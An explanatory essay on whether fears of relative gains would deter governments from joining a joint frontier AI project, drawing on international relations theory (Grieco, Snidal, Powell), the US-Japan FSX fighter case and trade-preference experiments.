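# Relative-gains fears among member states of a joint frontier AI project

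## What is a joint frontier AI project, and why might its members fear each other's gains?

In a joint frontier AI project, several governments would fund and oversee the building of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Such projects have so far only been proposed. Their advocates hope to replace a race between states or companies with one shared effort that members can afford and keep secure. A government deciding whether to join would consider what it could gain, and probably also what its partners could gain, since a partner that became much stronger through the project might later use that strength against it. International relations scholars call this worry a concern about relative gains, and they have argued since the 1980s about how often it keeps states from cooperating.

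### The technology and its cost

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as models that took more computing power to train than any before them and that may threaten national security. To train a model, a developer uses many specialised chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model without its maker's help. Running a trained model is called inference, and the chips and electricity it takes are inference compute. Training compute is the larger, one-off effort that produced the weights. Engineers measure it in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

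By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2×10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and 10,000 times as much to train GPT-4. He projected that another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, which would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The plainest argument for sharing that cost is that few governments would want to pay it alone.

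### The range of proposals

Many of the plans are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pooled money and expertise to build accelerators on a scale that no single country could have reached, according to Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute. The label now covers a wide range of proposals. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* uses it for a merger of frontier AI efforts into one secure and transparent project. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* calls for a European institution with a computing budget of €30–35 billion over three years. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviewed the literature, found overlapping and competing descriptions, and sorted them into five concepts. It then proposed to compare their value using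 Porter's five forces, a business-school method for judging the competitive pressures on an enterprise.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further than most proposals. It proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for systems that match or outdo people at most valuable work.) Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size, check that the other signatories did the same, and deny advanced chips to states that stayed out. The suggested ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Members would share the benefits equitably. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis expressly leave aside whether governments could agree to such a moratorium.

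*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, meant mainly to spread access. It would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to societies that commercial developers serve poorly. It might do so by contracting with existing laboratories, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk purchases for poorer countries. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that a neutral coalition with its own powerful AI could soften the consequences for a state that falls behind in a race.

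In Belfield's plan, the United States would lead a partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, increase its investment depending on the results, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and only then turn to agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would be a key reason to join.

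Other plans do not include the leading power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is written for "bridge powers", capable states other than the United States and China. Public AI (2025) presents a brief by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private laboratory named after the aircraft maker that several European countries built up together.

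Not everyone who wants international control of AI wants a joint project. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency instead. It would gladly support joint development combined with a pause if a credible package were offered.

### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from cooperation is how much better off it is than it would be without cooperating. Its relative gain is how much it gains compared with its partner.

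Suppose that states A and B would each reach 100 on some index of AI capability working alone, but in a joint project A reaches 130 and B reaches 160. A gains 30 points but ends up 30 behind B, when the two would otherwise have been level. A's government will join if it counts only its absolute gain, but if it cares only about the gap, it will give up its own 30 points to deny B 60. Real governments presumably fall somewhere between. Researchers use formal models, including a well-known one by Duncan Snidal, to work out when the gap weighs heavily enough to stop cooperation.

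A state can also lose in relative terms while staying ahead. If B would have reached only 50 alone but reaches 110 through the project, A and B still gain 30 and 60, but A's lead shrinks from 50 points to 20. A joint project might look roughly like this to whichever state has the best AI when negotiations begin.

Realists, who form one school of international relations, claim that states do think this way. They start from anarchy, their term for the absence of any authority above states. Since nobody will reliably come to a state's rescue, they argue, each must look after its own security, which depends on its strength compared with others. The Open University's introductory course *China and the USA* quotes the two standard statements of this view. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that even large absolute gains for both sides will not bring cooperation so long as each "fears how the other will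 use its increased capabilities". Joseph Grieco wrote in 1993 that states, because they want to survive, are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities".

In Waltz's sentence, cooperation fails *so long as* each side fears what the other will do. This condition leaves open how often states have that fear and about whom. On this account, a larger gain for a partner that will never turn hostile poses no security threat.

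The Open University course gives dependence as a second reason for concern. If one side needs the arrangement more, the other can threaten to withdraw. An AI project could easily create this imbalance. If a member's ministries, hospitals and banks all ran on the shared model, in data centres on a partner's soil, the partner could pressure that member without attacking it, by threatening to switch off the service.

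Gains from AI are also hard to confine to one field. Realists already watch economic strength because it can pay for armed forces, and AI may turn economic gains into military ones much more directly. Ho and colleagues point out that systems that help discover drugs have also been able to reinvent dangerous chemicals, and that the same software can help either a defender or an attacker search code for weaknesses. A member that takes a model home for its pharmaceutical industry therefore also acquires some of these other capabilities.

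Equal shares of the model would not mean equal gains, because what each member can do with it depends largely on what it already has. If two members received identical weights, one with ten times the other's inference compute could run roughly ten times as many copies. Ho and colleagues warn that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go far beyond access, and they cite the need for education, infrastructure and a local industry able to use the technology.

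### Cheating, free riding and unfairness

Governments have other complaints about their partners that sound like relative-gains fear and call for different remedies.

One is the fear of cheating. Suppose a signatory of MAGIC publicly shuts down its large training runs and then conducts one in a hidden data centre. Ho and colleagues expect that fear of such secret noncompliance would make some states especially reluctant to join high-stakes agreements on AI development, and they see monitoring large computing facilities as part of the answer. Monitoring does little to ease relative-gains fear. In the example above, A ended up 30 points behind even though both A and B kept every promise. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco's 1988 article, uses this difference to argue that liberal institutionalists had misread realism. Liberal institutionalists hold that international institutions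 help states to cooperate in spite of anarchy, and they had treated cheating as the main obstacle. Grieco replied that realists also see an honest partner's larger gain as an obstacle.

Free riding is a different problem. A free rider enjoys the benefits and leaves others to supply the resources. In a partnership led by the United States, an ally might run the finished model in every government office while contributing no money, chips or engineers. The members who did contribute would resent this, and they could charge the ally or shut it out. They would have little reason to fear a small ally, because it could not gain enough to threaten anybody, and the partner they do have reason to fear may well be the one that contributes the most.

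A member that feels unfairly treated is objecting to the rule for dividing costs and benefits. If it pays a fifth of the costs and receives a twentieth of the computing time, it has been badly treated, and would feel so no matter who received the rest. Designers of joint projects take this seriously. The International Center for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* lists benefit-sharing as one of four critical elements, along with scale, entrepreneurial leadership and security. But a fair division may still widen the gap between members. If members receive benefits in proportion to what they pay, the richest member pays the most and also gains the most. The equitable sharing that MAGIC promises might instead bring weaker members closer to the strongest, giving the strongest cause to worry about relative gains.

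One way to tell these apart in a real dispute is to imagine that every member has complied, paid its share and received a proportionate return. If a government would still object because of what a partner may do with its own gain, the fear is one of relative gains. Public statements are a poor guide, because a minister will find it much easier to ask an ally for a fair share than to say that the ally may one day be an enemy.

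### A rival outside and a rival inside

A state's fear of relative gains depends largely on which state it fears and whether that state belongs to the project. In the earlier example, A and B are at 130 and 160 if they cooperate and at 100 each if they do not. Suppose a third state, C, is outside the project at 150. If A refuses to join, it will be 50 points behind C. If it joins, it will be 20 points behind C and 30 behind B. When B is an old ally and C an adversary, A has a strong security reason to join, because doing so narrows the gap it fears. If there is no C and B is the adversary, the 30-point gap created by joining is itself the danger.

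Belfield's partnership excludes its rival, at least until its final phase, when agreements with adversaries might begin to change its character. MAGIC, by contrast, may well have rivals among its members. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest the United States and China as possible champions and offer Singapore as an example of a suitable site, partly because it has strong relations with both. Their scheme almost has to include rivals, because a worldwide moratorium is worth little if a state able to break it has not signed. A project of allies avoids strengthening an adversary directly but leaves that adversary free to race.

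Allies can fear each other's relative gains too. Their firms compete for the same customers, and an alliance may weaken once the threat behind it has passed, while an ally that gained an advantage in the meantime keeps it. Still, this fear is probably weaker among allies, and they probably spend more time arguing about free riding and fair shares.

### What members can contest

Members can fight over the gains at several points in a project's life. They may first fight over who decides what to train, when to stop and when to release a model. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to halt work whenever it cannot show that a system is safe, so somebody must have the authority to declare that it can't. An "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite consortium, is one proposal for settling who votes and with what weight. Members can also fight over whose firms build the data centres and write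 the software, since those firms gain skill as well as revenue.

Staff raise a similar problem, because researchers can take home what they learn. MAGIC would have its scientists work in separate compartments and would bar them from similar AI projects after they leave. It would also accept many states into the moratorium but perhaps only a few into the most advanced research, which some members are bound to see as second-class membership.

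Access means who may use the finished model and how much inference compute each user gets. Benefits are everything that follows from use, such as profits, patents and discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the early scientific results to be easy to share, because giving a result to one more member costs little or nothing. They acknowledge that the economic gains from general-purpose systems would have to be distributed deliberately.

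Finally, custody means possession of the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing them. In a joint project, that help would have to come from a member's government, quite possibly the strongest member's, and a government that guards the weights is also well placed to copy them.

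## When does concern about relative gains stop states from cooperating?

Realists and liberal institutionalists agree that no authority stands above states, but in the 1980s they disagreed about what a state wants from an agreement. Joseph Grieco expressed the realist answer as a formula in 1988. In separate 1991 articles, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell questioned how much followed from it. Snidal asked what happens when there are more than two states, and Powell asked why a state would care about its partner's gain.

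### Grieco's formula

The institutionalists based much of their case on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and neither can hold the other to a promise. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller 2024) gives typical payoffs. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5 when they could have lost 1. The institutionalists argued that states can escape this trap if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because a state that cheats now risks losing future cooperation. Institutions help by making cheating easier to spot.

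This argument takes for granted that each state looks only at its own payoff. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco noted that Arthur Stein, one of the scholars he was answering, had admitted as much and called it a liberal view of self-interest rather than a mercantilist one. Grieco proposed that a state's utility, meaning how much it values an agreement, has a second part:

U = V − k(W − V)

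Here V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, only the state's own gain counts, as the institutionalists assumed. If k is above zero, the state values the agreement less when its partner gains more than it does, and more when its partner gains less.

Suppose that state A would gain 6 from a joint project and state B would gain 10, and that both get 0 without it. The project is worth 6 − 4k to A, where k is the weight A puts on the gap between their gains, so A accepts only if k is below 1.5. If B makes a side payment of 1, the gains become 7 and 9, the project is worth 7 − 2k to A, and A accepts if k is below 3.5. A small payment can have this large an effect because it both raises A's gain and narrows the gap. But if B also cares about the gap, it loses more than the 1 it pays. With the same k, B's utility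 falls from 10 + 4k to 9 + 2k. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on the realist argument, gives a real example of side payments, the subsidies that helped bring Ireland and Italy into the European Monetary System, in which the German mark was the leading currency.

Concern about relative gains is different from fear of cheating, but it makes that fear worse, because it gives a state more reason to cheat and more to fear from being cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lone defector finishes 10 ahead. At k = 1, the defector values that outcome at 10 instead of 0, and the victim values it at −20 instead of −10. The values don't change when both cooperate or both defect, because neither is ahead. Suppose that each player would respond to a single betrayal by never cooperating again. At k = 0, that threat is enough to keep both cooperating if they value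 each round at 20 per cent or more of the one before it. At k = 1, they must value it at about 73 per cent or more.

Whether states cooperate then depends heavily on k. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even among allies. According to Knowt, it is lower between long-term allies who face a common enemy. It is higher when a state is in relative decline, or when the partner could easily turn its gains into military strength.

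Grieco also stated his view in words, and this version is stricter than the formula. He wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gave an example in which the two versions lead to different decisions. One state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state narrowly accepts. The formula is surely the better version, because a state following the verbal rule would turn down a gain of 100 if its partner stood to gain 101.

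Lieshout's other objection was that Grieco neglected the status quo. A state may hate that its ally gains far more from an alliance than it does, he wrote, but sign anyway because the common enemy would otherwise destroy it. In the example of A and B, A becomes much more willing to join if staying apart would bring losses. If each of them would lose 4 to an outside competitor by staying apart, A compares 6 − 4k with −4 and accepts until k exceeds 2.5. If only A would lose the 4, A accepts at any k, because it will end up 4 behind B whether it joins or not. Conversely, a state that would gain more than its partner may still refuse if it prefers the status quo, as a state with a comfortable lead in AI might.

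### More than two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, granted that states may seek relative gains and worked out what would follow. He agreed with the realists about a world of two states. If both care only about the gap between them, they cannot make a deal, since anything that puts one ahead puts the other behind by the same amount. He also agreed that relative-gains seeking is a good reason to treat anarchy between two states as a prisoner's dilemma. But he argued that it matters much less if the states' absolute gains do not already form a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

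The number of states matters because B's larger gain worsens A's position against B only, while A's own gain improves its position against every other state. To see this, suppose A compares its gain with the average gain of all the other states. In each case below, A gains 6 and B gains 10.

| States other than A | Their average gain | A refuses once k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 10 | 1.5 |
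| B and a third member that gains 6 | 8 | 3 |
| B and three further members that gain 6 each | 7 | 6 |
| B and a third member that gains 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| B and an outsider that gains nothing | 5 | no limit |

Each extra member that gains the same as A raises the threshold by 1.5. With ten such members besides A and B, A would refuse only if k exceeded 16.5. But a third member that gains 10, as B does, leaves the threshold unchanged, because A is still just as far behind the other members' average. New members make A more willing to cooperate only if they gain less than B.

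An outsider has a much bigger effect. If A and B cooperate while state C stays out and gains nothing, A is 4 behind B and 6 ahead of C. That puts A ahead of the average, so the more it cares about relative gains, the more it wants the project. C has just as strong a reason to find partners of its own. Relative-gains seeking could therefore produce rival groups of cooperating states, whereas the realists expected little cooperation. Snidal concluded that relative-gains seeking cannot support the realist critique, though it may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter far more than the rest.

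Averaging is a weakness of this example because it treats every other state as equally worrying to A. Instead, A can have separate sensitivities to B and C, k_B and k_C. If C stays outside the project and gains nothing, the project is worth 6 − 4k_B + 6k_C to A. If A's sensitivity to C is 1, A accepts until its sensitivity to B exceeds 3, twice the original threshold. Now suppose that B is an old enemy and C is a country A hardly thinks about, with sensitivities of 5 and 0.5. The project is then worth 6 − 20 + 3 = −11, so A refuses even though each state's gains are the same as before.

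The benefit of having an outsider also depends on keeping the project's results from it. If C steals or copies enough of them to gain 5, A's advantage over C falls from 6 to 1, while A is still 4 behind B.

It is not obvious which states to count when judging how a group's size affects cooperation. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review of this literature, Milner (1992) asked whether the general claim that small numbers help cooperation should count every state that might cooperate, those that negotiate, or only those that finally agree. An AI project could have thirty members of which only two had enough chips to do much with the model. Those two might then worry about relative gains as much as if they were the only members. A large membership also has a drawback, because, as Lieshout pointed out, cooperation is easier in a group small enough for members to notice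 when one of them fails to perform.

### Powell and the use of force

So far, k has been a number assigned to each state without explanation. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain it. He traced the two schools' disagreement to the constraints that states face, rather than to what states want, as the schools themselves had done.

Miller explains this with a comparison to economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and that they behave differently because their markets differ. Similarly, the states in Powell's model always want absolute gains. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could turn it into force and use it against them. Many of the differences between the two schools then become special cases of one model. States act much as institutionalists expect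 when the losses from using force are too high for it to be a realistic option, and much as realists expect when those losses are low.

In a simplified example, A and B each hold half of a stake worth 100, such as territory or influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes everything. While they are evenly matched, B has a 0.5 chance of winning, so it expects 50 from a war minus its losses in lives and money, which is less than the 50 it already has. Now suppose that an unequal joint project raises B's chance to 0.6. B then expects 60 minus those losses, so it gains by attacking only if they are worth less than 10. If they are worth 15, A can let B gain more from the project without fearing an attack.

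B may not need to fight to benefit from its advantage. If B would lose 4 by fighting, it can expect a net 56 from a war. To make peace equally attractive, A would have to let B's share of the stake rise from 50 to 56. This concession would cancel the 6 that A gained from the project.

This also shows where k might come from. Suppose the gap of 4 in the project's gains raises B's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.6, and everything is measured in the same units. If fighting would do B 4 units of harm, the gap does A 6 units of harm, so A's k is 1.5, the value at which A stopped cooperating when the formula was applied to gains of 6 and 10. If fighting would do B no harm, the gap does A 10 units of harm, k is 2.5, and A refuses. If fighting would do B 10 or more units of harm, k is zero, and A cares only about its own gain of 6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Powell's point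 that a government with the same goals can behave as realists or as institutionalists expect, depending on how harmful it is to use force.

Powell (1996) argued that the probability of war depends on the mismatch between how states divide the benefits and how power is distributed between them. When the mismatch is small, a state would gain too little by force to make fighting worthwhile. A project that makes one member, B, much stronger than another, A, creates a mismatch. B could promise never to exploit this advantage, but nobody could hold B to the promise once it was stronger. B could reassure A more reliably by paying it before the project shifts the balance of power.

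Miller reads Powell's later review essay, *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), as a complaint that both schools had confused effects with causes. How much a state cares about relative gains is a result of its security environment, including whether attack has the advantage over defence, and scholars need to explain that result. Anarchy alone can't explain it, because cooperation comes and goes even though anarchy is always present. Milner made the related observation that people living under a government also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, comparing life in New York City with life in Princeton, New Jersey.

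Miller also objects that the institutionalists' repeated game assumes both players will be there for the next round. If one of them can eliminate the other, they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of never cooperating again is worthless. This matters for any technology that might give one state a decisive advantage, because the threat would not deter cheating in the case governments would fear most.

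He goes further and, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, suggests that all gains are relative. On this view, anything important enough to fight over can be divided, and a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. This seems right about how states divide things but not about joint production. If A stands to gain 6 units and B 10, the 16 units exist only if both agree to the project. Any side payment to A reduces B's gain by the same amount, but both can still end up better off than they were.

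### The exchange of 1993 and a later model

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) is a three-way debate in the *American Political Science Review*, which had also published both 1991 articles. Grieco argued that Snidal's model rests on assumptions that let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that his main result, that relative gains have less effect as the number of states rises, does not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

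Snidal's extra proof is a serious answer to the charge, but a government can't use a theorem about the number of states to work out how many of them it needs to worry about. In the example with an old enemy and a distant outsider, A dealt with two other states and cared almost entirely about one. Where a government has a single overriding rival, Grieco's two-state picture is probably close enough, however many states take part.

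Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it leaves out important additional sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Bargaining power is probably one of them. In Knowt's summary, realists hold that a partner could convert its larger gain into military or bargaining power. For example, a state that depends on its partner's data centres can lose a dispute over fishing rights even when there is no prospect of war. Powell replied by discussing the value of different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints.

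By the end of the exchange, the disagreement was narrower than in 1988. Snidal and Powell each presented their work as building on both realism and its rival, and all three scholars were arguing about when relative gains matter.

James Fearon returned to the subject in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In his model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Both would save by keeping their forces small, but if the forces are too small, one side could profit by suddenly arming and attacking. Because arms also influence how the states settle other disputes, relative strength affects what each side gets even in years of peace, which partly answers Grieco's objection to Powell.

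### What the models imply for a joint frontier project

On Grieco's model, a government stops cooperating when k reaches its own gain divided by the gap between its gain and its partner's. This ratio is 1.5 for a member that gains 6 while its partner gains 10, and 6 if the partner gains only 7. Designers can raise the ratio by making the project more valuable to the weaker member or by narrowing the gap, and a side payment does both. Knowt adds that a state will commit more readily if it can leave or renegotiate when the gap becomes dangerous. This flexibility seems less useful for AI than for trade, because a country can reimpose a tariff but cannot make a former partner's engineers forget what they learned or be sure that the partner has deleted its copy of the weights.

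On Snidal's argument, concern about relative gains is less likely to stop a project among several allies facing a strong outsider than one between the two leading AI powers. If the United States and China built a joint model and no third state came close to either, each would compare itself only with the other. Adding smaller members would not change this much. Allies facing an outside rival could tolerate quite large gaps among themselves and would have a strong interest in keeping the rival out. The rival would then have good reason to set up its own project.

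Under Powell's approach, the designers would need to know whether one member could use its larger gain to coerce another, and how much it would lose by doing so. Members don't need equal shares if none of them could use force. If force is possible, they would do better to share the products that are hardest to convert into power, such as a new drug, and restrict those that are easiest to convert, such as the model weights. Heavy losses from fighting also protect the weaker member. If B would lose 60 by going to war, even a 0.9 chance of winning the stake of 100 leaves it with an expected 30, less than its present 50. Nuclear weapons may already put many pairs of states in this position.

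All of these models treat a state as one actor with one gain. Milner considered the neglect of domestic politics a serious weakness of the whole literature and expected research on domestic politics to produce the biggest advances. In a joint AI project, a company might gain a great deal while its government gained very little control over what the company did next, and it would then be hard to say what V was for that state.

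For AI, the most doubtful assumption is about how fast a lead turns into power and how long that power lasts. Suppose B comes out of the project with a better model but needs ten years to make much use of it in its armed forces and industry. A would have time to catch up, find other partners or leave. If B could use the same model within weeks to break into A's military networks, none of those responses would come soon enough. Geography may also offer less protection. Lieshout's model draws on Kenneth Boulding's old rule that a nation can bring less strength to bear the further from home it operates, but distance limits software much less than it limits soldiers.

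A brief lead is harmless only if it disappears before the state that holds it can use it. If B has a 0.8 chance of winning this year, fighting would reduce its payoff by 20, and the two sides will be level again next year, then B can expect 60 from attacking now and nothing extra from waiting. It would therefore have to act before its lead disappeared.

A lead could instead grow by itself, because better AI helps its owner build better AI. If A's gain stays at 6 while the gap doubles from 4 to 8 and then to 16, the k at which A refuses falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and then to less than 0.4. A would have to judge the project by the gap it expects years later, when B may no longer need A's cooperation. AI could also lower the cost of using force, which would matter even if the odds of winning stayed the same. In the earlier example, where B's chance of winning was 0.6, cutting the cost from 15 to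 5 would make an attack worthwhile.

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so a government would have to guess them before signing. It would probably guess high for a country it already distrusted, and might not estimate them at all for an old ally.

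## Do governments act on relative-gains fears?

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested whether realism or liberal institutionalism better explained how two friendly parties, the United States and the European Community, behaved under the Tokyo Round trade codes. Governments adopted these codes in trade talks that ended in 1979, to limit non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to imports other than customs duties. They included codes on product standards, import licensing, customs valuation, government purchasing and subsidies (Grey, *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"*). Grieco looked at compliance and disputes between 1980 and 1987, and at attempts in the same years to write further rules.

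This case is a good test because the same two partners were working under several codes at once, so general trust or hostility between them can't explain any difference in how well the codes worked. Institutionalists would expect trouble where cheating was hard to detect, while realists would expect it where one side thought the other would gain more. Grieco concluded that realism fitted the record better. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they worry above all about losing ground to their partners.

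It is less clear what the Europeans would have feared. Most of the Community's members were military allies of the United States and relied on it for protection, so they had little reason to fear an American attack. But Europe could have lost jobs, and perhaps whole industries, if American firms won more public contracts in Europe than European firms won in America.

### American policy towards Japan

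Michael Mastanduno's 1991 article *Do Relative Gains Matter?* examined how the United States responded to the industrial policy of its ally Japan in three fields (the FSX fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television). Mastanduno saw clear signs of relative-gains seeking in how Washington made its decisions.

The US-Japanese fighter project is the best-documented case. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a history based on interviews with scores of officials, begins in 1985, when Japan was planning its first world-class fighter since the Second World War. American defence officials pressed Japan to modify an existing American aircraft instead. They wanted the two air forces to be able to operate together, and to stop Japan from building an independent arms industry that might support a more independent security policy. In 1988 Japan agreed to develop a modified F-16 jointly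 with the United States.

Japan would pay for all of the development. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*, a review by Congress's audit agency, American firms would get 40 per cent of a budget of about $1.2 billion, or roughly $480 million. Under the agreement, the United States would also receive free any technology that Japanese engineers developed from F-16 data, which was known as flowback. It could buy technology that Japan had developed alone. GAO listed four such technologies: the radar, the mission computer, the inertial reference system and the electronic warfare system.

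Pentagon negotiators thought they had won the FS-X negotiations with Japan, but early in 1989 members of Congress attacked the agreement as a giveaway to America's toughest economic competitor. Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator, wrote in the *Washington Post* that Japan had taken over in television sets, video recorders and semiconductors and would now do the same in aircraft. Eleven senators asked President Bush to delay the deal, and he let the Commerce Department join the Pentagon in a review. GAO's *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment Program* (1989) records that the Defense and State Departments had negotiated without consulting Commerce. The administration then asked Japan for clarifications. Congress passed a resolution adding conditions, Bush vetoed it, and the project went ahead.

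The two departments' fears called for opposite remedies. The Pentagon wanted to hand over the F-16's technical data, because Japan would not learn to design its own fighter if it built an American one. Lorell explains that such data convey the "know-how" of making an aircraft but not the "know-why" of developing one. Commerce and its allies in Congress wanted to withhold data, especially the source code for the flight-control and mission computers, so that Japan could not use them to build airliners. Nearly every independent assessment had found that the F-16 technology had little direct commercial use. Commerce and its allies still got some of the restrictions they wanted, and Japan wrote its own flight-control software. The aircraft gradually became an almost entirely new Japanese fighter, the outcome the Pentagon had set out to prevent.

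The dispute over Japanese improvements lasted well into development. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* reports that in 1993 Japan asked to reclassify 12 technologies as its own, which would have ended America's free access to them. In 1994 the United States accepted the change for 4 of the 12.

FSX is good evidence that relative-gains fears can change the terms of a deal, but weaker evidence that they stop one, since the United States signed. Refusing would have made little sense even for a government worried about relative gains, because Japan would probably have built its own fighter without giving American firms any work or technology.

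Satellites and television had different outcomes. Washington took up satellites under Super 301, a US trade law provision aimed at countries that kept out American exports, and in 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign firms bid for some of the satellites its public bodies bought. Porges, a former lawyer at the US trade representative's office, describes how Super 301 and FSX together set off sharp debates in both countries in 1989. Advocates of government action on high-definition television made much the same case as the critics of FSX. Crane argued that the choice of an advanced television system could open new markets and secure America's technology base, or damage both its economy and its national security. Although the fear of falling behind was widely shared, the Bush administration disliked industrial subsidies and declined to fund a large programme.

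Japan seems to have behaved similarly. It guarded its relative position more closely against the United States and Western Europe than against China, even though the United States was its most important military ally.

### Trading with likely enemies

If security fear drives relative-gains seeking, states should be most careful with countries they may have to fight. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and America's trade with Japan before the Second. He concluded that relative economic gains had not mattered much in either case.

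He thought this was because power was spread among several states. Alliances could shift, so a government could not be sure that giving up trade would make it safer. He also expected gaps in the gains from trade to be small between the countries that threaten each other most, and he pointed out that cutting off trade can make an enemy more dangerous. His sharpest criticism was that earlier studies had exaggerated relative-gains seeking because they did not separate policies meant to make a country safer from policies meant to make it richer.

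There are only two cases, and the American one can be read as evidence for or against the argument, since the United States did cut off Japan's oil in 1941. The argument also depends on there being several great powers.

A larger comparison, however, reaches a similar result to Liberman's. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compares trade between seven pairs of states before, during and after wars since 1870, and finds that in most cases war had no significant effect on it. *Trade in War* examines why states trade with their enemies during wars, from the Crimean War to the conflicts after the Cold War. It argues that a government at war weighs the military danger of trading in a product against the revenue it would lose by stopping, including revenue that would go to neutral countries instead. The danger depends heavily on how quickly the enemy can turn its gains into military strength, so a product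 with a slow effect may be safe to sell even in wartime. States at war therefore do act on relative-gains fears, but only for some products.

Peacetime trade patterns also give the realists some support. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them, as one would expect if governments worried that a trading partner might spend its gains on weapons. But allies may also trade more because they share laws, languages or political systems.

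John Matthews suggested a way to reconcile such findings. He argued in 1996 that relative gains matter mainly when they accumulate, so that an advantage today makes it easier to win another tomorrow. A partner that gets a good price for a shipload of wheat gains only the extra money, but one that learns to make jet engines may spend the profits from selling them on research and then make better ones. Prestowitz was warning about cumulative gains when he placed aircraft after televisions and semiconductors.

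### Experiments on individuals

Experiments can change the partner's gain and leave everything else alone, which history never does. Most of them ask ordinary people about trade.

David Rousseau's *Motivations for choice* (2002) found that concern about relative gains depends on a person's beliefs, the opponent and the context. He surveyed students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. They were more willing to accept it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. The respondents may have been thinking about economic competition. Military threat can't easily explain the difference, because Japan was an ally and Russia had a huge nuclear arsenal.

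Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro used twelve invented scenarios to vary both the trading partner and the division of gains. Many of their American respondents reasoned as realists would. They were most eager to restrict trade when the United States lost ground to a country that was both rich and an enemy.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, told each of 2,350 Americans in a national sample about a trade policy that would create jobs in the United States and destroy them in the partner country, do the reverse, or create jobs in both. Support was 69 per cent higher when the United States gained. Whether the partner also gained made no difference overall. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one of the two groups told the United States would gain and 2.74 in the other, a gap that could easily be chance.

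But that average combined two opposite reactions. Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy among groups, at least two months before the experiment. People below the median preferred the policy that helped both countries, while people above it preferred the one that hurt the partner. The half of the sample who thought that trade helps one country by hurting another also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. The study estimated that holding this view cut the odds of stronger support for the mutually beneficial policy, compared with the one that hurt the partner, by about a further 44 per cent.

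Respondents also thought the United States had gained more when its partner lost jobs, even though the American gain was the same. People can apparently resent a partner's gain while sincerely believing that they are counting only American jobs.

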